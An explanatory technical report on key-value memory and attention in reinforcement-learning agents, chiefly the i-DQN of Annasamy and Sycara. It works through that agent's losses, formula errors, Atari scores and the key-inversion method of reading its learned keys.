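# Key-value memory and attention in reinforcement-learning agents: what their readable weights show

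## What are key-value memory and attention, and why would they make an agent readable?

Key-value memory stores a neural network's information in pairs. Each pair has a key, which is a vector used to find the entry, and a value, which is what the memory returns. The network usually reads this memory using attention. It compares a vector for its current situation with every key and gives each entry an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the entry's share of the result. The weights of one read sum to 1. Some researchers build game-playing agents around this kind of read, partly because a person can print the weights and see which entries a decision drew on. It is harder to determine whether the weights explain the decision.

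### Agents and the deep Q-network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. In Atari 2600 games, the field's standard test, the state is roughly what is on the screen, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in score. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point scored a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

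An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. One way to get a good policy is to learn Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. If its Q-values are accurate, the agent can choose the action with the highest one. According to the Bellman equation, an action's Q-value should equal the reward it brings plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state. Training improves the Q-value estimates by reducing the difference between the two sides of this equation.

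A table with one row per state would work for a tiny game, but Atari games have too many possible screens. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Its input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Two convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and a further layer of 256 units condenses the result into a vector called the embedding. The layers that produce the embedding are the encoder. A last layer turns the embedding into one Q-value per action, and each game has between 4 and 18 actions. With the same design and settings for every game, the network beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats this step from raw pixels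 to joystick actions as a major achievement.

The DQN also has a "replay memory" of past experience, but uses it only for training. The agent does not consult it when choosing an action, so it is not a memory in the sense meant here.

The last layers are hard to read because nobody gave the 256 numbers in the final hidden layer a meaning. Each output is the Q-value of a known action, but it is a weighted sum of those numbers. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) show in *Graying the black box* how much work it takes to find a meaning afterwards. They recorded the last hidden layer of a DQN, 512 units in their version, for 120,000 game states and reduced the data to a map on which similar states lie close together. They then coloured the map by hand-made features, such as the player's position or the number of lives left, and clicked through the points to look at the screens. They found that the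 network grouped states into clusters that a person could describe, but every description came from the analysts' own features, which they had to extract game by game.

Single units are not much better as a starting point. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes a unit in an image network that responds both to cats and to the fronts of cars. A network can also code a feature in the joint state of many units, in which case one unit carries only part of the code. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) found both clear and mixed units in a small DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft. One unit was active almost exactly when both legs touched the ground. Another was active when the craft was high up, or moving fast sideways, or airborne with certain kinds of rotation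 or drift. The researchers call this unit a "high-energy" detector, but their formula for it is a list of alternative conditions. They chose a network with only 64 units per layer because wider ones earned similar rewards but had units that matched describable concepts less well. The network's input was eight numbers rather than an image.

### One read of a memory

A key-value memory compares the embedding with stored keys, each paired with a value. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, liken this arrangement to a book's index, which helps a reader find the right page, while the meaning is in the text. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016) applies the same split to answering questions, with keys that should match the question and values that should match the answer.

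The vector that goes looking is the query. In the simplest agents the query is the embedding itself. A read then runs as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the query with each key, that is, multiply matching components and add them up. The result is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way.
2. Apply the softmax function: raise e to the power of each dot product and divide by the total. This gives the attention weights.
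3. Multiply each stored value by its weight and add up the products.

In symbols, wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ), and the output is Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ. Take a query of (1, 0) and a memory with three entries:

| Key | Dot product | e to that power | Attention weight | Stored value | Weight × stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.65 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −5 | −0.45 |
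| (1, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1 | | 6.20 |

If the stored values are returns, the read gives an estimated return of about 6.2, and a person can see that this estimate comes mostly from the entry at (2, 0).

These numbers need to be read with care. The key (1, 1) has a stored value of 0 and adds nothing to the sum, but deleting it raises the output from 6.2 to 8.2 because its weight goes to the other two keys, mostly to (2, 0). The weight of 0.67 is also not a degree of confidence on a fixed scale. Doubling the query to (2, 0) keeps its direction the same but raises the top weight to 0.87. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) divide every dot product by the square root of the number of components before the softmax, because they suspected that large dot products make the gradients very small during training. With the original query,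 dividing by √2 lowers the top weight from 0.67 to 0.58. How peaked the weights look therefore depends partly on the formula the designer chose.

Softmax is one of several options. Gershman and colleagues describe a general read with two interchangeable parts, a measure of similarity and an operation that pushes similar entries apart. The sharpest such operation returns only the best match. This is ideal when there is no noise, but a little noise can change which entry is returned. In the example, a query of (1, 0.99) would return 10 and a query of (0.99, 1) would return −5. Softmax gives about 1.7 and 1.6 for the same queries, but its three weights are all near a third, so a reader learns little from them about which entry mattered.

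The key-value form alone does not make a network readable. Gershman and colleagues restate a result by Irie and others about ordinary linear layers. A linear layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same output as its starting weights plus a memory that stores every training input as a key and the matching error signal as its value. By that standard the last layer of a DQN is a key-value memory too, but nobody could read it. It has an entry for every training example, and the weights on those entries need not be positive or sum to 1. Readable designs add a restriction, such as a short list of keys or keys that stand for something a person can look at. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, argue for their i-DQN agent on these grounds. It computes Q-values from a small table of learned keys, so people can inspect the vectors that stand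 for a given action and return. Annasamy and Sycara consider such vectors almost impossible to find in fully connected layers.

### What an agent can attend to

The same arithmetic serves three rather different purposes, and a weight means something different in each.

An agent can attend to entries in a table that persists across games. A high weight on an entry means that the present situation resembles it. The i-DQN works this way, and so does Neural Episodic Control, a 2017 design whose table grows as the agent visits new states.

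An agent can also attend to regions of the current image. The keys then come from those regions and change with every frame, as in the agent that Mott and colleagues built in 2019. A high weight means that a region supplied much of what the read returned.

Alternatively, the agent can attend to its own past observations. Ramani (2019), in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes a fixed-size memory that adds the latest observation and drops the oldest. The agent compares the current observation with each stored one and uses a softmax to turn the comparisons into weights, so a high weight identifies a particular past moment.

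The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced for translation and which now underlies large language models, uses the same kind of read. Learned linear maps give each position in a sequence a query, a key and a stored value, and each position's query is compared with the keys of the others. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) explicitly treats attention in language models as key-value memory, with keys as indices and stored values as content. But transformers do many more reads. The original encoder has six layers with eight parallel reads in each, which gives 48 sets of weights per position, while a small agent might have only a handful in total. Vaswani and colleagues nonetheless mentioned, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed some attention patterns that seemed to follow the grammar of sentences.

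### Kinds of explanation

The saliency map is an older alternative to attention weights that works on any network. It shows how much the output changes when each part of the input changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the screen, running the agent on the blurred frame and taking half the squared difference between the new output and the old. They repeat this for patches across the frame, about 256 on an 80 by 80 image if the patches are five pixels apart. In Pong, a blur over the ball makes its position uncertain, and if the agent's output hardly changes, the agent was not relying on the ball in that frame. They chose a blur over a grey square because the square would add edges and colour that were never in the game. Other methods use the gradient, the output's rate of change with respect to each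 pixel, which takes little compute but tends to correspond to changes that no real screen would show.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts attention maps as one kind of saliency map, and they make up 15 of the 32 saliency works it covers. Other saliency maps come from experiments on the finished agent, whereas an attention weight is a number the agent computes on the way to its output. Recording that number doesn't involve changing anything to test the effect.

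Saulières also draws the common distinction between local explanations, which account for one choice of action, and global explanations, which describe the policy as a whole. A saliency map and the weights of one read are both local. A table of keys could support a global explanation, since the keys stay the same whatever is on the screen.

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reports what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers. Asking people whether an explanation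 looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires something like an intervention, such as removing the part that supposedly mattered and seeing whether the decision changes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still considers readable, persuasive explanations that don't match the model's actual process a current problem, and treats usefulness to the reader as a further quality to measure.

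Jacovi and Goldberg treat labels such as "inherently interpretable" as claims that need proof, and they use attention as an example. They also think that probably no method can give strictly faithful explanations, and they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs. That seems the fairer standard for the agents in this report too.

### The hope, and the two links it leaves out

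Attention could make an agent readable because its weights are part of the agent's computation, so no separate explainer has to guess at that computation. If a decision must pass through the read from memory, the weights should show what the decision was based on. But they describe only the read, not how the agent encoded the keys and values beforehand or how it uses the result to choose an action.

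Before the agent reads from memory, an encoder turns its observation into an embedding. The encoder is usually a convolutional network of the same kind as the DQN's, and just as opaque. A weight of 0.9 on a key shows that the embedding matched that key far better than the others, but not which pixels were responsible. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say an encoder should keep what matters for the task and discard the rest. In their example, a self-driving car can ignore the colour of the buildings but not the state of the traffic lights. If the encoder lost the state of the lights anyway, a red light and a green light would give the same embedding and the same weights, so no one could detect the loss from the weights. One way to examine the encoding is to train a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into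 an image, and look at the result.

In the simplest designs, the link from the read's weights to the action is simple arithmetic. Even there, an agent with a separate read for each action chooses by comparing the results, so the weights behind the chosen action only partly explain why it was chosen. In other designs, a further network processes the result of the read, and the stored values may be vectors with no obvious meaning. The transformer weakens the premise that information must pass through the read to affect the output. Vaswani and colleagues gave every attention layer a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so information about a position can reach the final answer without going through that layer's read.

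## How does an agent compute a Q-value from a table of learned keys?

The i-DQN replaces the last layer of a deep Q-network with a small table. Each action has 20 keys, each stored with a value that represents a possible return. The agent compares its embedding of the screen with an action's keys to get attention weights, then uses them to compute the Q-value as a weighted average of the stored values. The meaning of those weights depends on how Annasamy and Sycara trained the table. They used four loss functions, which are measures of error that training reduces.

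### The table and the read

Annasamy and Sycara kept the general design of the DQN's encoder, with three convolutional layers and an embedding of 256 numbers. The agent uses this embedding as the query to read the table.

The keys are also vectors of 256 numbers, and each action has its own set of 20. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so its table holds 180 keys. They start as small random vectors, and gradient descent adjusts them together with the encoder. Before training, Annasamy and Sycara draw the 20 stored values uniformly at random between −25 and 25. These values never change, and all the actions share them.

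The attention weights are the softmax of the dot products between the embedding and the action's keys. If wᵢᵃ is the weight on action a's i-th key in state s, and vᵢ is that key's stored value, then

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢᵃ vᵢ

The agent performs this read once for each action and compares the resulting Q-values. In Ms. Pac-Man that means nine reads per decision.

Freezing the stored values gives each key a stable label. If training could change the values, a key might stand for a return of 5 early on and −12 later. All actions share the same values, which makes their weights easy to compare. Annasamy and Sycara print these weights as attention maps, which are grids with a row for each action and a column for each return. A dark cell in the row for "right" and the column for 20 means that the embedding matched the key for that action and return.

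### Why the weights can stand for a distribution of returns

Different sets of weights can give the same Q-value. Suppose an action has only three keys, with stored values −20, 0 and 20. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give Q = 0. If the weights are read as probabilities, the first set describes equal chances of returning −20 and 20, and the second describes a certain return of 0. The standard deviation is 20 for the first set and 0 for the second.

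The *Bellman loss* is the same in these cases because it depends on the weights only through the average they produce. It is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and its target, the other side of the Bellman equation, and it has a coefficient of 1 in the total loss. An agent could reduce this loss using just two keys per action, the ones with the lowest and highest stored values, because mixtures of those two can produce every Q-value in between. Its weights would then be useless as a forecast, even though the agent might play well.

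Annasamy and Sycara therefore add a *distributional loss*, also with a coefficient of 1. The idea comes from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a network to predict the probabilities of different returns as well as the average. Their agent, C51, has a grid of 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and for each action it uses a softmax to assign a probability to each return. The Bellman equation has a version for whole distributions: the return from the present state has the same distribution as the reward plus γ times the return from the next state. In the i-DQN, the 20 stored values take the place of C51's grid, and one training step works like this:

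1. In the next state, take the attention weights of the action with the highest Q-value.
2. Move each stored value v to r + γv, where r is the reward, and let its weight move with it.
3. The moved values will rarely coincide with stored values, so split each weight between the two nearest stored values, with the larger share going to the nearer one. If a value has moved past the end of the range, put all its weight on the last stored value.
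4. Adjust the network so that its weights for the current state and action come closer to this target.

In the same three-key table, with no reward and γ = 0.99, if the next state's weights are (0.5, 0, 0.5), the target for the current state is (0.495, 0.01, 0.495). If they are (0, 1, 0), the target is (0, 1, 0). Both targets have an average return of 0, so the Bellman loss doesn't distinguish them, but the distributional loss trains each weight toward its own target. This justifies reading a weight as the predicted probability of a return near the key's stored value.

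Bellemare and colleagues describe a situation in Space Invaders where three of the actions made the agent fire its laser too early and eventually lose the game. C51's forecast gave those actions a substantial probability of a return of 0, and gave the safe actions little. An average would have combined losing and surviving into a single return that would never occur. Learning distributions also improved play. Across 57 Atari games, C51's median score was 178% of the human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN.

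Some of the predicted spread comes from the method, however. Suppose the next state has a certain return of 0 and the current step brings a reward of 5. The return is then certain to be 5, but the three-key table has no entry for that value. The projection in step 3 gives weights of (0, 0.75, 0.25), which have the correct average but a spread of 8.7. Bellemare and colleagues saw something similar in C51, whose predictions were often close to bell curves although the Atari games are deterministic, and they suspected that the fixed grid was the cause. The i-DQN has a much coarser scale than C51, whose grid points are 0.4 apart, because twenty random values between −25 and 25 are about 2.4 apart on average. In experiments on five games, Bellemare and colleagues found that more grid points always helped and that too few could lead to poor play.

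The random spacing also needs a slightly different projection, because the formula in Bellemare and colleagues' paper assumes equal gaps. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) gives the form the i-DQN needs, which uses the actual gap between each pair of neighbours. Annasamy and Sycara refer only to "the projection operator" without giving a formula.

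Annasamy and Sycara's printed formula for the distributional loss has a mistake. They define the loss as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and then reduce it to a cross-entropy, which they print as −Σ tᵢwᵢ, where tᵢ is the target for weight wᵢ. The correct expression is −Σ tᵢ log wᵢ. With the target (0, 0.75, 0.25), the correct loss is smallest when the weights equal the target. The printed one is smallest at (0, 1, 0), which puts all the weight on the most likely return and gives a Q-value of 0 instead of 5. Since they name both the KL divergence and the cross-entropy, the missing logarithm is probably a slip in the text. Bellemare and colleagues train C51 on the correct cross-entropy, and *Plasticine* (2025) describes C51 with the same KL divergence.

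When the weights match their target, the Q-value normally matches the Bellman target too, because splitting a weight between neighbours preserves the average as long as no value falls outside the range. The two losses therefore overlap, but the distributional one seems to matter more. On Ms. Pac-Man, Annasamy and Sycara got an average score of 4,916 when they multiplied the distributional coefficient by ten and 4,054 when they multiplied the Bellman coefficient by ten. Both were below the score of about 6,100 at the standard settings.

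C51's last layer is closer to a table of keys than Annasamy and Sycara suggest. It follows the DQN's design, in which every output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. The layer therefore has a weight vector for each pair of action and return, and the network takes the dot product of each vector with the hidden layer before applying the softmax. Apart from an added constant, the i-DQN reads its keys in the same way. The vector for "right, return of 10" could be taken directly from C51's last layer. The i-DQN is more distinctive in also training its embeddings to be decodable, so that a person can try to interpret such a vector by decoding it.

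### Keeping the embeddings decodable and the keys in use

The *reconstruction loss* trains a decoder, built roughly as the encoder in reverse, that can then be applied to a key. The loss is half the sum of squared differences between the decoded image and the original frames. Without it, the encoder could drop anything that did not help to predict returns. The loss's coefficient is only 0.05 because Annasamy and Sycara found that larger ones gave clearer pictures but much lower scores.

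The *diversity loss*, with a coefficient of 0.01, is meant to stop the agent from relying on a few keys. The keys and the weights develop together, so a key that matches well early in training gets more updates, and the others may never be used. Annasamy and Sycara report that without this loss the network can settle on a small set of keys for each action.

They borrowed the formula from *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017). The network in that paper reads each sentence 30 times, with a separate set of attention weights over the words each time. To encourage the reads to pick out different words, Lin and colleagues put the weights in a matrix A with one row per read and penalised ‖AAᵀ − I‖², the sum of squared differences between AAᵀ and the identity matrix I. The penalty pushes the off-diagonal entries of AAᵀ, which measure how much two reads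 overlap, towards 0, and the diagonal entries, which measure how concentrated each read is, towards 1. With the penalty, the network's accuracy at predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews rose from 61.7% to 64.2%.

In the i-DQN, each row of A holds the weights for a different game state in the training batch, so the penalty pushes different states to use different keys. Thirty reads of one sentence can reasonably put their weight on different words, but two nearly identical game states ought to have nearly identical weights. Because every key has a fixed stored value, forcing two states to use different keys also forces their predicted returns to differ. The penalty also favours putting all of a state's weight on one key, although a state with a truly uncertain return should have its weight on several.

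The target is also impossible to reach at the published settings. A batch has 32 states and each action has 20 keys, so A has 32 rows and 20 columns. The rank of AAᵀ, its number of independent directions, is therefore at most 20, but the target is a 32 by 32 identity matrix, which has rank 32. The penalty is therefore at least 12, one for each missing direction.

Annasamy and Sycara expected the penalty to concentrate each state's attention on one key in the ideal case, but with 32 states and 20 keys, that doesn't minimize the penalty. If every state uses exactly one key and the states share the keys as evenly as possible, 12 pairs of states overlap completely and the penalty is 24. If instead 20 states use one key each and the other 12 spread their weight evenly over all 20 keys, the penalty is about 12.4. The penalty is therefore lower for a batch in which some states have sharp weights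 and others have completely flat ones, whatever their returns. The small coefficient limits this effect, and Annasamy and Sycara observed that the weights covered only a few keys in practice. Still, the penalty may partly explain why some weights look confident and others unsure.

### Using the spread to explore

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may never find out that another action is better. The DQN deals with this by choosing a random action a small fraction of the time. The i-DQN instead uses its weights to compute the spread U of the predicted returns for each action and, during training, takes the action with the highest value of Q + 0.01 × U.

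The formula for U also contains an error, and it appears in both the preprint and the published version. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the spread should be

U(s, a) = √( Σᵢ wᵢᵃ vᵢ² − Q(s, a)² )

Annasamy and Sycara print the two terms under the square root in the opposite order. For weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) on −20, 0 and 20, the correct formula gives √(400 − 0) = 20, while theirs gives √(0 − 400), the square root of a negative number. The printed formula never gives a real number unless the spread is zero, so their working agent presumably used the correct one.

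In the three-key example, suppose that moving left has weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and moving right has (0, 1, 0). Both Q-values are 0, but left gets a bonus of 0.2 and right gets none, so the agent tries left. Returns between −25 and 25 have a spread of at most 25, which limits the bonus to 0.25. A bonus this small can only change the choice between actions whose Q-values are already close.

The spread in returns, which Annasamy and Sycara call the model's uncertainty, can have two sources. The agent may have too little experience to know the return, in which case trying the action is informative, or the outcome may depend on chance, which more experience won't reduce. Bellemare and colleagues stress that the distribution they define describes chance in the agent's interaction with the game "rather than some measure of uncertainty about the environment itself".

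During training, the spread of a learned distribution mixes randomness in the payouts with the agent's uncertainty from limited experience. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can mislead an agent choosing between ten slot machines. The best machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 1 and the others' have 5. An agent with a constant bonus for spread keeps returning to the worse machines, because their payouts stay noisy however often it plays them. The i-DQN also keeps its bonus constant. Mavrin and colleagues instead shrink the bonus over time, in proportion to √(log t / t) after t steps, and count only the spread on the upper side of the distribution. An agent with these changes beat an otherwise similar distributional agent on 12 of 14 hard Atari games. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement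 Learning* (2023) reports that the same bonus works better when the spread is estimated more accurately, which is a further reason for caution with a table of 20 coarse values.

Annasamy and Sycara tried factors of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the bonus and saw no significant effect on the i-DQN's scores. It therefore isn't clear that the bonus helps the agent much, and something else may account for its good results.

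### What a key at the end of the range means

The distributional loss assigns every return above the highest stored value to that value's key, so a weight on the top key represents returns of that value or more. Likewise, a weight on the bottom key represents returns of the lowest stored value or less. Bellemare and colleagues note that C51 also treats all returns beyond its limit as equivalent. How often this matters depends on the size of the rewards.

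Annasamy and Sycara's published settings are puzzling because they combine a range up to 25 with no reward clipping. That range would be reasonable for clipped rewards, which Mnih and colleagues used to train the original DQN, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. On raw scores, a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points, so three pellets in quick succession already bring a return of more than 25. Most ordinary states would have returns above the top of the range, the Q-values of all safe actions would crowd together near the maximum, and a key labelled 25 would indicate little more than that the game is going well. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a practical weakness of C51, because its range often needs readjusting when the size of the rewards changes.

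Perhaps the entry is wrong and the agent did train on clipped or rescaled rewards. The top key would then stand for something like 25 or more rewards, after discounting, with a pellet and a ghost counting the same. Annasamy and Sycara mainly decode and discuss the keys labelled 25, whose meaning differs considerably between the two readings.

For one action in Ms. Pac-Man, Annasamy and Sycara show keys labelled with values of 25, 3, −11 and −25. Twenty random draws from the stated range would come within half a point of both ends only about 3% of the time, so either the labels are approximate or the values were not purely random.

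An attention map for Pong raises a more serious doubt about treating the weights as forecasts. Annasamy and Sycara describe it as showing that the agent expects a return of −25 "with very high probability" if it moves left. That return is impossible, because a game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points. The worst possible return is therefore −21, and discounting brings it closer to zero. The map comes from their comparison of training with and without the diversity loss, so it may not be typical of the finished agent, but it shows that a forecast can have a very high weight and still be wrong. The distributional loss trains the weights to be probabilities, but their accuracy would need to be checked against the returns the agent actually gets.

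### Scores

A readable agent that plays badly would tell us little about how capable agents work, so Annasamy and Sycara also tested how well the i-DQN plays. They chose eight Atari games, seven of which other researchers had classed as hard to explore. They mainly compared the i-DQN with their own version of Double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values. Both agents trained for 10 million frames.

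| Game | i-DQN, 10 million frames | Double DQN, 10 million frames | Distributional DQN (C51), up to 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 2,381 | 1,533 | 4,056 |
| Freeway | 28.8 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| Frostbite | 3,968 | 754 | 3,938 |
| Gravitar | 517 | 280 | 681 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,132 | 2,251 | 3,769 |
| Q*bert | 19,138 | 10,227 | 16,956 |
| Space Invaders | 979 | 563 | 6,869 |
| Venture | 985 | 71 | 1,107 |

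The i-DQN did better than Double DQN on every game, and by a wide margin on Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Venture. It took about twice as long to train because of the extra losses. The last column and the scores for three other agents designed for better exploration come from other researchers' published results. The i-DQN beat all three on five of the eight games, although one had trained for up to 40 million frames and the other two for up to 200 million.

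The different frame budgets mostly disadvantage the i-DQN, so its wins over those agents are impressive, but other features of the comparison favour it. The results come from only three random seeds per game, and Annasamy and Sycara averaged the best result of each run, which tends to inflate the results of an agent whose scores fluctuate. The scores also come from training, on the same games the agent learned from.

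The scores also don't show that the table of keys helps, because the i-DQN differs from the Double DQN baseline in its last layer, its losses and its exploration rule. The distributional loss alone could explain much of the gap. For example, rewards are rare in Venture, but C51, which also uses a distributional loss, scored 1,107 there against 98 for Double DQN. C51 had more training but no exploration bonus, so the i-DQN's jump from 71 to 985 may not be due to its bonus. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites later work in which distributional losses encouraged exploration by themselves. The safer conclusion is that a readable last layer did not prevent the agent from playing well.

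### Do the embeddings gather around the keys?

Annasamy and Sycara think of the keys as cluster centres, so the key for "right, return of 25" represents all the states in which the agent expects a return of 25 from moving right. To check this, they used t-SNE, which plots long vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep similar ones close together. In the plots for Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders, the embeddings form well-separated clusters, and the keys lie among them. The embeddings of a Double DQN on Ms. Pac-Man do not separate easily.

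The decoder trains only on embeddings of real screens, so the decoded image of a key far from all of them would be hard to trust. The agent compares keys and embeddings by dot product, which doesn't measure distance. Annasamy and Sycara argue that this comparison means the two must lie in a similar space, but an embedding of (1, 0) has a larger dot product with the distant key (10, 0) than with the identical key (1, 0).

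The softmax also allows all 20 keys of an action to shift by the same vector without changing the agent's weights or Q-values, because every dot product for that action changes by the same amount and the change cancels out. The agent's decisions therefore don't determine where its keys are. The evidence that the keys ended up near the embeddings comes from the plots, and it is modest because t-SNE distorts distances when it flattens 256 dimensions into two.

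The clusters are less surprising. Training pushes the encoder to give each state a large dot product with the key that matches its return, so states with similar expected returns should end up together. The clusters show that the agent sorts situations by action and expected return, but not what the situations in a cluster have in common on the screen.

The same limit applies to a single weight. Suppose one Ms. Pac-Man state has a row of pellets to the right, and another has a ghost to the right that the player can eat. If the agent expects a return of about 20 from moving right in each state, both can produce a high weight on the same key. The weight gives the agent's forecast for moving right, but it would be the same whether the encoder had detected the pellets, the ghost or only the player's position in a familiar corner of the maze. Highly concentrated weights don't show that the encoder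 detected everything, either. When Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet next to a familiar route, the agent's weights stayed highly concentrated and it left the pellet uneaten. The embedding contains the features behind the forecast, but the read reduces it to 20 numbers per action. Annasamy and Sycara try to recover some of those features through key inversion, which feeds a key to the decoder.

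## What does decoding a stored key back into an image prove?

The label of an i-DQN key gives an action and a return, such as "right, 25", but a person can't tell from the key's 256 numbers which screens it matches. Key inversion, which decodes the key into an image, can suggest what the key stands for, but the image alone doesn't show that the agent's decisions depend on anything in it.

### From key to picture

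The decoder has a fully connected layer followed by layers that build up the image from a small grid. It trains with the rest of the agent on embeddings of real screens. After training, Annasamy and Sycara give the decoder a key in place of an embedding. They call the resulting images global explanations because they don't depend on the current screen.

"Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks" compares its approach to earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox, who trained a network to turn image features back into pictures. Their network was only for visualisation and didn't change the features. The i-DQN's decoder does affect them, because the reconstruction loss also trains the encoder. Some of what a person sees in a decoded picture may be there only because of that training.

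The decoder is never trained on keys, and keys form differently from embeddings. Suppose the agent trains on a screen with embedding h. Under the distributional loss, plain gradient descent changes key i in proportion to (tᵢ − wᵢ)h, where wᵢ is the key's attention weight and tᵢ is its target. If three keys each have a weight of one third and the targets are (0, 0.75, 0.25), the update adds 0.42h to the second key and subtracts 0.33h from the first and 0.08h from the third, all multiplied by a small learning rate. The i-DQN's optimiser rescales these steps, but training still builds each key by adding some embeddings and subtracting others. The resulting key may not resemble the embedding of any typical screen, so decoding it may not produce a typical screen.

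### Yellow blobs

For Ms. Pac-Man, Annasamy and Sycara decoded the keys with a return of 25. The pictures show yellow blobs in many positions, which differ between actions. They hypothesise that the blobs are Pac-Man and that the agent has memorised these positions. If so, the agent should move right and expect a return of 25 whenever Pac-Man is at one of the blobs in the picture for "right, 25". They show several screens where this happens. In Space Invaders, the decoded keys seem to show particular arrangements of the player's ship and the aliens, and the agent has a strong tendency to shoot from the far left.

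The decoder's squared-error loss could explain why the image has several Pac-Man blobs when a real screen has only one Pac-Man. If a vector could represent either of two screens equally well, the image with the lowest expected error is their average, which shows a faint Pac-Man in each place. We would therefore expect a key that covered many positions to produce many blobs. However, the matching screens are only examples, and Annasamy and Sycara don't count how often Pac-Man was at a blob but the agent did something else.

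### The agreement score

They did test the pictures as a whole, by checking whether a person could use them to predict the agent's actions mechanically:

1. Decode every key of a trained agent, which gives 180 pictures in Ms. Pac-Man.
2. Compare the current screen with each picture by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two images divided by their lengths. For each action, apply a softmax to the 20 results to get weights.
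3. Use these weights in place of the agent's own to compute Q-values and the exploration bonus, and pick an action.
4. Record how often this action is the one the agent takes, averaged over five runs.

They repeated the test with variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a range of possible embeddings instead of a single one. A coefficient β sets how strongly training pushes these ranges towards a standard shape.

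| Encoder and decoder | Agreement, colour | Agreement, grey and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 30.8% | 19.9% |
| Variational, β = 0 | 29.8% | 18.1% |
| Deeper variational, β = 0 | 23.7% | 14.6% |
| Variational, β = 0.01 | 16.8% | 11.0% |

Annasamy and Sycara consider even the best result disappointing. They write that 80–90% agreement would have suggested that the network was memorising arrangements of objects. For comparison, they note that choosing randomly among nine actions would give about 11% agreement.

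That baseline is too low, because the agent uses some actions more often than others. Three of them (right, down-left and up-left) make up nearly 65% of its choices, so the most common action must account for at least a third of that, or about 22%. If the test runs had the same mix of actions, always guessing that action would match the agent's choice at least that often, without any pictures. All four greyscale results are below 22%. The best colour result is above it, but if one action made up 31% of the agent's choices, always guessing that action would do just as well.

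A more lenient baseline is to guess at random with the same frequencies as the agent. This would match the agent at least 16% of the time, and two of the greyscale results are below that. The colour pictures may well carry some information about the agent's choices, but the scores don't show that they carry much.

### Why was agreement so low?

Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the decoder generalises poorly to keys, which it is meant to explain but never saw in training. Some evidence for this is that pictures for the more common combinations of action and return tend to have less noise. They also interpolated in a straight line from a key to the embedding of a real screen, decoding the vector at each of several steps. Most of the space between the two could be decoded, but the shapes and colours of objects were not always clear at the keys.

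In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) saw a similar problem in MuZero, an agent that plans by predicting its own future hidden states. They trained a decoder with the agent, then tested it on screens from the earliest stage of training, which the finished agent no longer encountered. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and the ball in Pong were blurry or missing in the decoded images.

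Pixel similarity may also be a poor measure. If a screen has 1,000 equally bright pixels, 990 belonging to the maze and 10 to Pac-Man, a picture with Pac-Man in the same place has a cosine similarity of 1, and one with Pac-Man somewhere else has 0.99. After the softmax, the correct picture gets only about 1% more weight than the wrong one, so a little noise in the maze could reverse their order.

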